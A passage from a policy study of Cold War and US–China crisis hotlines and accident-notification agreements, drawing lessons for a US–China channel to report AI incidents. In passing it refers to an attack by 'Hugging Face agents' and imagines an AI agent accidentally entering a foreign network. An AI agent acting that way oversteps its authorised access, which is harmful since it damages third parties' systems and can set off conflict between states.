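The 1963 memorandum did not oblige either government to send a message. The September 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War added a duty to notify the other side of certain events. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems and any interference with those systems. These duties apply only if the reporting government judges that the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side must also give advance notice of test missiles that it plans to fire beyond its own territory towards the other. Both governments are to use the hotline for urgent messages.

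The United States and the Soviet Union discussed an agreement on nuclear accidents in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in late 1969. Neither government refused the idea outright, but they disagreed over what else to include. In July 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, suggested that the two countries also act jointly against any third country that tried to provoke a nuclear war. The Americans saw that this was aimed at China and declined. The negotiators then dealt with accidents separately, and the two governments signed that agreement eight months before they agreed on missile limits.

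There is little public evidence of how well the duty to report accidents has worked. In October 1986 an explosion and fire crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, east of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan within about a day and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. Governments had signed the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl a week earlier. Moscow disclosed an embarrassing failure promptly, but it could not have hidden the accident for long because the submarine had surfaced where American aircraft could see it.

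The order of events is encouraging for the US–China channel. Washington and Moscow first opened a line with no duties attached, and eight years later they agreed on what they must report. The list of events that required a report was also short enough to fit on a page. Nothing guarantees that a US–China line would lead to reporting duties, though, and AI developers could cause many accidents in eight years.

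### Letting the other side look

Soviet leaders resisted foreign observation much longer than they resisted exchanging messages. At Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air, a plan that became known as Open Skies. Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. He had reason to object, because the trade would have been unequal even if both sides had followed the same rules. Foreigners could already learn a great deal about the United States from maps and newspapers, while secrecy hid how few long-range weapons the Soviet Union had.

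Satellites later photographed both countries without permission, so overflights could expose fewer secrets. Even so, no US president revived the proposal until 1989. By the time governments signed the treaty in March 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia signed in its place.

The Soviet Union changed its position on inspection at a conference of 35 states in Stockholm. In January 1984, NATO countries proposed that governments announce large military exercises in advance and let others inspect them. Soviet diplomats called inspection a cover for espionage and wanted general pledges not to use force. On 29 August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the conference that his country would accept inspections on its territory. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, later wrote that the General Staff had opposed the concession and that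 the Politburo sent Akhromeyev to announce it so that the military could not disown it.

The final document required 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection in the Soviet Union in August 1987, near Minsk.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the launch agreement followed quickly. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner led a group that recommended the centres in 1983. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary. In the same period Moscow accepted a faster hotline but turned down a separate link between the two armed forces. Reagan and Gorbachev asked experts to study the centres after their Geneva summit in November 1985, and their foreign ministers signed the agreement to create them in September 1987. From May 1988 the launch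 agreement required each side to use its centre to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. Reagan had first proposed such notices in 1982, as part of strategic weapons talks that did not produce a treaty until 1991.

### The centre that never opened

In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. In September 1998 Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed to share early-warning data. Russian and American officers then sat together in Colorado for about three weeks around New Year 2000, in case the date change caused false alarms in their computers.

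That temporary centre worked, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to open a permanent one in Moscow, but it never opened. Officials quarrelled over taxes on American equipment and liability for accidents, and the two governments were also in dispute over missile defence. Later attempts to revive the project failed.

The Joint Data Exchange Center never opened, even though it followed a frightening incident and a successful trial, its cost was small, and both presidents had signed a separate agreement on it. Such favourable conditions can get an agreement signed, but people still have to find a building, hire staff and settle the tax bill. Washington and Beijing could make the same failure less likely by publishing an opening date for the AI channel and naming the office at each end.

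### Why Moscow moved

A frightening crisis best explains the timing of the hotline, and collisions probably helped to bring about the naval talks. But fear does not always produce agreement. In 1983, Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise might conceal an attack, yet this did not lead them to accept inspection at Stockholm the next year. The Norwegian rocket incident led to a signed agreement for a centre, but the centre was never set up. A crisis seems to help most when a simple proposal is ready, as in December 1962, when the American paper arrived within two months of the crisis. Governments that want a duty to report AI accidents should therefore draft the triggers for reporting before a serious accident happens.

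New leadership explains the later agreements much better than the earlier ones. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and within 39 months his government had accepted inspection, the centres and launch notices. Khrushchev was in office both when Moscow tied the hotline to disarmament and when it accepted the hotline separately. Brezhnev led the party throughout the delay over incidents at sea. In that case the new leader was an American, Nixon, who took office in January 1969 and made arms control an early priority.

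Parts of the Soviet armed forces sometimes disagreed with each other. The navy wanted protection for its ships and liked dealing with the US Navy as an equal, while the General Staff resisted inspectors. An outside government can use such differences by offering something that one department wants, though it needs the leader's support if a more powerful department objects.

The size of the concessions required helps to explain which proposals Moscow accepted, but not when. The hotline required as small a concession in July 1962 as in April 1963. Observation is a partial exception, because satellites had already reduced the secrecy that Open Skies threatened.

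Separation from larger demands has the broadest support. The two governments separated the hotline from the disarmament treaty and the accidents agreement from the talks on missile limits, and they did not hold up the launch agreement for the treaty on strategic weapons. In each case they signed the smaller agreement first. Separation may partly reflect an existing willingness to agree, since a government that wants an agreement stops attaching other demands to it. Even so, it is the only condition in this list that negotiators can largely control. For AI, this is a reason to keep incident warnings out of any bargain over chips or tariffs.

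### The proposals that died

The seven successful proposals in the table were included because they ended in a signature, so their median delay of 46 months is not evidence of how likely a refused proposal is to succeed eventually. The success rate would be 50% if seven other refused proposals had failed, and 10% if 63 had. Failures are hard to count because governments publish and archive signed treaties, whereas a rejected proposal may survive only in a delegate's notes.

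According to the official history of the hotline, by April 1962 the United States had proposed six kinds of measure to reduce the risk of war: advance notice of military movements, observation posts, further inspection arrangements, exchanges of military missions, better communications between leaders, and a commission to study the subject. Only the communications link became an agreement within the next two years. Notice of exercises and inspection returned in other forms decades later. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests a lower rate of success than a list of treaties would.

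Some agreements failed because Western governments refused them. In May 1955, two months before Eisenhower's proposal, the Soviet Union suggested observation posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to guard against surprise attack, as part of a larger disarmament plan. A conference on surprise attack in 1958 ended without agreement. Moscow looks like the only hesitant partner partly because most histories in English start from the proposals Washington wanted.

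### What remains in 2026

The arrangements for sending messages have outlasted those for observing and inspecting the other country. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed in December 2021. After invading Ukraine, Russia also stopped carrying out the inspection and data rules that developed from the Stockholm agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, along with its separate notification system.

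Neither government is known to have withdrawn from the hotline, the accidents agreement, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the risk reduction centres or the launch agreement, though an agreement can remain in force without being used much. The two navies held their annual consultation in Moscow in May 2021, after missing 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). There is no public record of a later one. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that the presidents had a secure line and said it was not in use.

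The next day, Russia fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia's risk reduction centre had warned its American counterpart about 30 minutes earlier. Peskov said that Russia had no obligation to give this warning, because the missile's range was too short for the 1988 agreement to apply.

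## How China has treated crisis channels and pledges

On 25 September 2024, two months before Russia gave notice of the Dnipro missile, China warned the United States before firing a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, though no agreement required it to. The test was China's first of this kind over the open ocean since 1980. But in February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two governments had a telephone link for crises.

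China's agreement to set up a crisis channel has not reliably meant that someone would answer it. The table lists each agreement and shows separately how it was used in ordinary times and in a crisis.

| Arrangement | Agreed | In ordinary times | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultation with the US | January 1998 | Regular meetings, with gaps and suspensions | Has no crisis procedure |
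| Leaders' line with the US | Spring 1998 | Used within weeks | Jiang Zemin put off a call in May 1999 |
| Defence telephone link with the US | February 2008 | Earthquake relief in 2008, routine calls from 2013 | Call refused in February 2023 |
| Launch notices with Russia | October 2009 | Renewed in 2020; no public log | No known case |
| Memoranda on notification and encounters with the US | November 2014 | Annual reviews | Risky intercepts continued |
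| Cybercrime dialogue and hotline with the US | September 2015 | Three meetings by the end of 2016 | No known case |
| Crisis communications working group with the US | October 2020 | Four meetings by November 2026 | First met during a war scare |

### The collision near Hainan

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 was the first confidence-building measure between the American and Chinese armed forces, according to UDN. It provided for little beyond meetings about safety at sea and in the air. Kan (2014) points out in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a study for the US Congress, that it contained nothing on how to communicate in a crisis. The two militaries held their first joint exercise under it, a search-and-rescue drill, only after eight years of talks, and they held no meetings in 2007.

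A hotline between the American and Chinese presidents opened in spring 1998, and Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin used it that May to discuss India's nuclear tests. A year later an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for almost a week.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where Chinese forces held its crew of 24 for 11 days. It was a Sunday, and the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could find nobody at the foreign ministry, according to a diplomat's recollections in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). Prueher recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026) that the ministry summoned him at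 about nine that evening and opened the meeting with five accusations and demands.

Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific during the crisis, learned part of the reason at a seminar in Beijing some years later. Officials in Hainan had sent the capital five reports, including one each from the navy, the army, the governor and the senior party official, and all five differed. Chinese participants told Blair that officials had not known what to do. Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* records that most analysts at the time believed the armed forces controlled all the information reaching China's leaders. Blair's account makes that less likely, since civilians sent reports too, but either conflicting reports or military control of information would have left the foreign ministry with little it could safely tell an ambassador.

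A few weeks before the collision, Blair had the American defence attaché warn Chinese officers that their pilots were flying dangerously close. He never found out whether the warning got any further than that meeting.

Kan concludes from the episode that personal ties were no use in a crisis. Prueher had cultivated two men close to Jiang, a bank president and a party official, and said he used them when he thought the foreign ministry was not passing on his views correctly. These accounts are compatible, because the contacts did nothing in the first hours, when Beijing itself lacked the facts, but seem to have helped during the negotiation that followed. The negotiation ended with a letter, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, in which Prueher (2001) told the Chinese people and the pilot's family that the Americans were "very sorry for their loss".

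### A telephone link with a waiting period

The Pentagon formally proposed a defence hotline with China in February 2004. Kan found that the Chinese military gave no encouraging sign until June 2007. The two governments signed an agreement in February 2008, and the four-year delay is close to the median for the Soviet agreements.

The link's first operational call, in May 2008, was a success. Admiral Timothy Keating told a Chinese general about two American aircraft bringing relief supplies to Sichuan after an earthquake. But the Chinese military did not agree to use the link generally until May 2011. From 2013 the Obama administration used it for routine conversations, hoping that a line in regular use would also work in a crisis.

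Under the "hotline" arrangement, one capital requests a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to The Standard's *It just rang*. Officials may talk sooner if both want to. If a government had taken the full 48 hours to respond to a request about the Hugging Face agents, their attack would have been mostly over by then.

It is unclear how often China has ignored the hotline. The Standard quotes Kristen Gunness, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who said "no one answered" during an incident in March 2009, when Chinese vessels were harassing American surveillance ships. But Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, told reporters that month that he had not used the hotline, though other officials may have tried a different number.

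### Rules for close encounters

At a summit in June 2013, Xi Jinping proposed that the US and Chinese militaries notify each other of major activities and agree on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They signed a memorandum on each in November 2014 and added an annex on aircraft in 2015. The notification memorandum set up a way to report activities, but reporting was voluntary.

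China's navy blocked a broader code for unplanned encounters at sea when Pacific navies met in Malaysia in 2012. It approved the code in April 2014, when it hosted the same forum in Qingdao.

Agreed rules did not stop dangerous flying. In October 2023 the Pentagon official Michael Chase said, in the Atlantic Council's *Analyzing the Pentagon’s 2023 China Military Power Report*, that Chinese pilots had carried out more than 280 "coercive and risky" intercepts of US and allied aircraft in about two years. The count is American, and some of the intercepts fell outside the rules, which bound only Chinese and American forces. The Pentagon reported a substantial fall in such intercepts after Xi met Joe Biden that November. If pilots changed their behaviour that quickly, orders from Beijing probably mattered more than the rules, which had not changed.

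The two militaries still review the rules every year. In 2026 they met first in Hawaii in May and then in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### Suspension, a balloon and a second start

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In response, China's foreign ministry cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. The ministry's list did not include the hotline, although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes the response as a suspension of it. The hotline remained in place but was of little use if the Chinese side would not talk.

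Six months later a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course, while American officials said it was spying. A US fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023. Within hours the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the crisis line, but Wei declined, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the "proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Jefferson Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) reported that the Chinese government had already called the shooting an "overreaction" and lodged a formal complaint with the American embassy.

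The balloon is the closest of these cases to an AI accident. If China's account that the airship had strayed was true, China had the most to gain from a warning, which it could have sent before the balloon became a scandal, but no such warning is known. *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023), a commentary from Singapore, suggests that Chinese officials shared information slowly because they did not think the balloon was important. A technician whose AI agent has accidentally entered a foreign network could also misjudge the incident as unimportant and be slow to report it.

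Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the military talks. Senior officers spoke by video that December, and the maritime meetings resumed in April 2024. But political disputes still interrupted contacts. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. That November, Austin's new counterpart, Dong Jun, refused to meet him in Laos for the same reason.

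The governments have also disagreed about who should talk to whom. In 2025 Washington wanted its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to speak to Zhang Youxia, vice-chairman of the commission that commands China's armed forces. Beijing offered Dong, the defence minister, according to *Nikkei*. The difference matters because a Chinese defence minister is mainly a diplomat and cannot order a ship to turn round. Hegseth eventually met Dong in Malaysia that autumn, and they agreed to set up military channels.

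### The 2015 cyber pledge

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreigners who profited from theft through hacking, and at the end of August the Washington Post reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi Jinping was due in Washington within weeks. He sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, who negotiated there for four days.

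On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year and open a hotline for disputes about those requests. Ministers or senior officials had met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with another, which met once, in October 2017.

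The promise was unusually precise, but whether hacking broke it depended on the hackers' motive. Both governments could still spy for national security. To prove a violation, an investigator who found Chinese hackers in an aircraft maker's network also had to show that they meant to help a Chinese competitor and not the Chinese air force.

FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known measurement in *Redline Drawn* (2016). It tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. It recorded 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and the spring of 2016, 182 on American networks and 80 in 25 other countries. Active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

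FireEye could count only the cases it found through its investigations and its customers' equipment. If Chinese groups had been inside 100 networks in both months but had become better at hiding, so that FireEye's chance of noticing each intrusion fell from 60% to 10%, it would have recorded the same fall, from 60 to 10.

The fall also began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, so something else must have started it.

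| Explanation | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Break-ins stayed low afterwards | The fall began too early |
| Criminal charges and the threat of sanctions | The charges came just before the fall, and the threat just before the negotiation | Few of the accused were likely ever to face an American court |
| Xi's tighter control of the army and his campaign against corruption | Some military hackers had reportedly been working for private profit | The largest army reforms came only at the end of 2015 |
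| Better concealment | FireEye saw fewer but more skilful operations | Clumsier groups would still have left traces |

FireEye credited political and military reform in China, public exposure and American pressure. This seems right. The pledge probably helped Xi justify restraint that he wanted for domestic reasons, and the threat of sanctions added urgency. FireEye's count is not enough to estimate how much the pledge added.

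Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement. The attempts failed, so nobody could establish what the hackers would have done with the data.

Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later prosecutors charged two men with working for Chinese state security to steal from at least 45 technology companies and government agencies, and American officials called this a violation of the pledge. China's foreign ministry denied the charges. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of technology theft, so Beijing had less to gain from restraint. This is a plausible reason for a rise in theft, but Chinese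 hackers may simply have become easier to detect again.

China negotiated quickly when it faced a specific penalty on a known date, which is encouraging for AI warnings. But victims could discover breaches of the pledge themselves, and a threat of sanctions would be less useful against a government that quietly failed to report an accident.

### Two meetings on AI in 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. The American side said the two had discussed safety and risk management, and that it had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum. Neither side announced a joint result, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

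In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own written accounts of the meeting, unlike Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding two years later. The statement included no means of verification and probably required no change, because neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its weapons. Still, it shows that China will state a limit on military AI in writing when the wording is short and does not single China out.

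Chinese diplomats had reportedly resisted such a statement for months, and the two leaders met only a few weeks before the end of Biden's term. A year of AI diplomacy produced only one sentence, and the 2026 incident channel already requires more than that.

### The memorandum China wants

China is keener than the United States on the military memorandum. Chinese officials proposed it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover, according to Kommersant, which cites a report in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the plan on 26 September 2026, separately from its list of summit results. The White House left it off its list, and the Pentagon had not confirmed it by the next day, UDN reported.

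China did not say in its announcement whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define the events that require a call. The AI texts have the same gaps. China may find it easier to be enthusiastic about the memorandum while it has no operative terms, but this will not be clear until the United States produces a draft.

China's defence ministry counts the crisis communications working group's November meeting in Washington as its fourth, though UA.News calls it the first. If the ministry's count starts with a video conference in October 2020, the group has met only four times in six years. The Pentagon said the two sides discussed additional channels and practical ways to reduce risk. The Chinese ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later and spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

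In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the memorandum. A deadline in the action plan would be a simple way to find out which government is delaying the memorandum.

### Notices that China did send

Under an agreement reached in October 2009, China and Russia must tell each other in advance about certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. In December 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. They publish no log of notifications, so outsiders cannot tell how faithfully either side has complied, though the renewal suggests that both were satisfied. China has no comparable agreement with the United States, and it has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which more than 140 countries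 promise to announce such launches.

China has accepted a binding duty to notify another state of launches, so it does not object to such duties in principle. But that state was a friendly neighbour whose radars would have detected many of the launches anyway.

China's notice to the United States before its September 2024 missile test revealed little, because American satellites would have detected the missile within seconds, and it reduced the danger that somebody would mistake the test for an attack. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction. China did not give the same notice to every country under or near the missile's path. Japan complained that China had told it only to expect falling space debris.

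China also talked to the United States during a scare in October 2020, when rumours spread in China that Donald Trump might attack Chinese-held islands in the South China Sea before the US election. South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* called the rumours unfounded. On 28 and 29 October the two militaries held the first meeting of the crisis communications working group and agreed that they needed ways to communicate promptly in a crisis, according to Defense-Aerospace. The next day General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and assured him that no attack was coming. Milley called again on 8 January 2021, two days after a mob stormed the US Capitol. He later told the Senate that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried.

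Li took both calls. Beijing was frightened and wanted the information Milley was offering, whereas in 2023 Austin was calling to explain what the United States had just done to a Chinese aircraft.

### What drew China into arms control

China once rejected most arms control as a trick by the superpowers. By 1970 it had signed 10–20% of the agreements open to it, and by 1996 it had signed 85–90%, according to the political scientists Michael Swaine and Alastair Iain Johnston. Johnston's *Social States* (2008) finds that threats and payments explain less of this change than one might expect.

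Johnston describes three ways in which joining an institution changed Chinese behaviour. Officials copied the institution's procedures because they needed to function there. They also wanted approval and disliked being blamed. Some were persuaded that cooperation made China safer.

China began copying other states' practices when it joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980. It had to train diplomats and scientists who could read and write technical papers, and these specialists then had a professional interest in further talks.

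The desire to avoid blame mattered most in the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in knowledge. Chinese negotiators at first demanded an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, but they dropped the demand in June 1996, and China signed that September. Johnston found no reward or threat big enough to explain the decision. His interviews suggested that China feared appearing to wreck a treaty that most countries wanted, including the developing countries whose opinion Beijing valued.

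The clearest example of persuasion was in the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security body founded in 1994. Chinese officials were suspicious of confidence-building measures at first, but within a few years some who attended regularly were defending the measures at home. In 1997 China co-chaired a meeting on them in Beijing.

A sceptic can reply that China signed the test ban after finishing its last series of tests in July 1996 and has never ratified it, though neither has the United States. Johnston also had to rely heavily on interviews with the diplomats concerned, who might prefer to describe themselves as open to persuasion. His argument still fits China's handling of the naval code, which it blocked at a meeting abroad and approved at one it hosted.

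If Johnston is right, a private channel between two governments lacks much of what influenced China in the 1990s. Other countries cannot praise or blame Beijing for messages they never hear about. The governments could create a little of that pressure by publishing the number of successful test messages each year. Persuasion also takes repeated meetings among the same people, and four working-group sessions in six years are too few.

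### Does a hotline encourage risk?

One objection Chinese officials have to crisis channels is that a reliable line might lead American ships and aircraft to patrol more close to China. The danger of a collision is one of the few things that might persuade Washington to send fewer, and a reliable line would make a collision easier to manage.

Chinese sources usually emphasize the patrols themselves. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister in 2001, wrote that the Hainan collision "seemed accidental" but had "a certain inevitability", because American flights had become more frequent and had come closer to China despite repeated protests. At a forum in Singapore in June 2023, the defence minister Li Shangfu argued that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. After maritime talks in 2026, the Chinese military issued a statement praising communication and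 opposing "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

Simple arithmetic supports this logic. If a channel reduces the harm from each accident by 30% but the United States increases its patrols by more than about 43%, the extra accidents outweigh the benefit to China. China also has to weigh the loss of a deterrent and the intelligence that additional patrols would collect.

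American officials reply that the patrols are lawful because they take place outside China's territorial waters, and that they would continue with or without a hotline. The second claim is supported by the fact that American surveillance flights resumed after the Hainan collision, even though the crisis channels had failed. Tang complains that the flights resumed almost as soon as the crew went home. Blair remembers a pause of a couple of months, followed by flights with American fighters nearby, and says Chinese pilots then behaved better.

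The Americans also point out that China conducts similar surveillance. Kan reports that its navy sent surveillance ships into the waters off Hawaii and Guam from 2012 onwards, while China protested about American ships in the equivalent waters off its own coast. Similar Soviet operations helped make the Incidents at Sea Agreement attractive to Moscow. China's interest in safe encounters should grow as its fleet sails further.

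The Chinese and Western militaries accuse each other of trying to build trust in the wrong order. Chen Zhou, a researcher at a Chinese military academy, said in 2011 that Western armed forces saw transparency as the way to build trust, while China's saw trust as a condition for transparency. A 1999 study by David Finkelstein and John Unangst, which Kan cites, found the same split. American officers wanted to start with small practical contacts and build from there, while Chinese officers wanted leaders to settle the strategic questions first.

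American conduct has also given China reasons to be reluctant. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship and found none, but the United States refused to apologise. Many Chinese officials never believed the American explanation that outdated maps had led planners to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the National Security Agency had broken into the networks of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, while Washington was criticising Beijing for hacking.

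The United States has also withheld contact. It suspended military exchanges after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, and Donald Rumsfeld restricted them after the 2001 collision. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Li Shangfu for buying Russian weapons. It kept the sanctions when he became defence minister in 2023, then criticised him for refusing to meet Austin. On 2 October 2021 an American nuclear submarine, the USS *Connecticut*, struck an underwater mountain in the South China Sea. The US Navy announced the accident five days later with few details, and China's foreign ministry accused it of secrecy.

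The Chinese objection applies less directly to AI, because a warning about a runaway agent does not make it safer for American aircraft to approach China. But Beijing could argue that an incident channel gives Washington cover to continue a dangerous race, especially since Trump announced the channel while refusing to slow down.

### What went with an answered call

The famous cases give a misleading success rate because newspapers report unanswered calls but seldom report routine ones. The cases are still useful for comparing circumstances.

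China's willingness to talk mattered more than the legal status of the line. Its officers answered after an earthquake and when they feared an attack. They answered late or not at all in 1999, 2001 and 2023, after Chinese people had died or an American aircraft had destroyed Chinese property. Taking those calls could have looked like accepting the American version of events.

China has also been more reliable when officials settled a message's content in advance. A launch notice contains a time and place, and nobody has to decide who was at fault. Austin's call would have required Wei to improvise on a sensitive subject, probably without clear instructions.

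In 2001, officials on the Chinese side lacked authority and information, and Beijing received five conflicting reports. China has since built new crisis-management systems, but the balloon episode suggests that local or technical officials may still not recognise an incident in time. An AI contact office would need the power to question a laboratory directly and to send a first message before it has a full account.

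Regular contact helped less than its supporters hoped. The routine calls of 2013 did not prevent the refusal of 2023, and China has repeatedly suspended scheduled meetings to punish Washington over Taiwan. Chen would instead reserve the hotline for true emergencies, but that would make each call more serious and so perhaps harder to accept. Automatic test messages seem a better compromise, because they keep the equipment and staff ready without requiring a call that a minister could refuse.

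The evidence favours a written AI warning over a request for a phone call. The sender should be able to deliver it without the other side answering, and the recipient should only have to acknowledge it, without conceding anything about blame. The governments could also agree not to suspend the incident channel during disputes over Taiwan or trade. China has never made that promise for its military talks, so its answer would be informative. But in almost every failure in this history, China did not answer when Washington called. The record includes very few cases in which China had to decide whether to call first about an embarrassing accident of its own.

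## Whether states report their own accidents

Unlike a hotline, which only needs somebody to answer it, a duty to notify requires a government to report its own failure to a rival. The US–China record has almost no cases that test whether a government will do this. Four other reporting duties offer some evidence. Two concern accidents and outbreaks. The other two mostly concern laboratories and nuclear sites, but they too require a government to disclose facts about itself that a rival could use.

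| Duty | Rule | Participation | A promise kept | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents (1986) | Tell affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at once | 136 parties | Japan, 2011 | Ruthenium cloud, 2017 |
| Disease (2005) | Tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event | 196 parties | China and bird flu, 2013 | China and COVID-19, 2019–20 |
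| Biological research (1986) | File a report by 15 April each year | 113 reports in 2024, about 60% of parties | Yearly American and Chinese reports | Soviet reports during a secret weapons programme |
| Indian and Pakistani nuclear sites (1988) | Exchange lists every 1 January | 35 exchanges in 35 years | The exchange of January 2026 | No missed exchange, but a late admission about a stray missile in 2022 |

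### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials about it and got a denial. Soviet television announced the accident at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. No treaty required Moscow to tell anyone. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on such warnings the year before, but they made no visible difference.

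Governments then wrote a binding rule in five months. They adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October, 30 days after three states had agreed to be bound. If an accident could send radioactive material across a border and affect another country's safety, the government must say at once what happened, when and where, and pass on further details as it gets them. The rule covers accidents at private companies as well as state facilities, but it lets each government decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

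The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* reports 136 parties, including four international organisations. The Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, shows that Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025, though Uzbekistan opted out of the paragraph on binding settlement of disputes. Membership is weak evidence that a state will report honestly, because most members have never had an accident they needed to report.

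On 11 March 2011, a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the government told the IAEA of trouble there within hours. It could hardly have hidden the disaster, since people around the world were watching the flood on television. But the government depended on TEPCO, the private company that ran the plant, for details. Fuel began to melt on the first day, but TEPCO spoke only of "core damage" until May. Five years later, investigators found that the company's president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

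A smaller case is better evidence of willingness to report. In June 2008 a nuclear plant at Krško, in Slovenia, leaked cooling water inside its building. Nothing escaped from the building, so the convention did not require a warning, but Slovenia alerted the IAEA, the European Union and its neighbours the same day. The regulator used the wrong form, and Austria at first mistook the warning for a drill.

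The clearest failure came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none admitted to an accident. Olivier Masson and dozens of colleagues concluded in 2019 that the cloud had most probably come from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak complex. Russia's state nuclear company denied it. The concentrations were too low to harm people elsewhere in Europe, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the material was Russian. A reluctant government can make this argument whenever the duty to report depends on an accident's "significance".

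### Disease outbreaks

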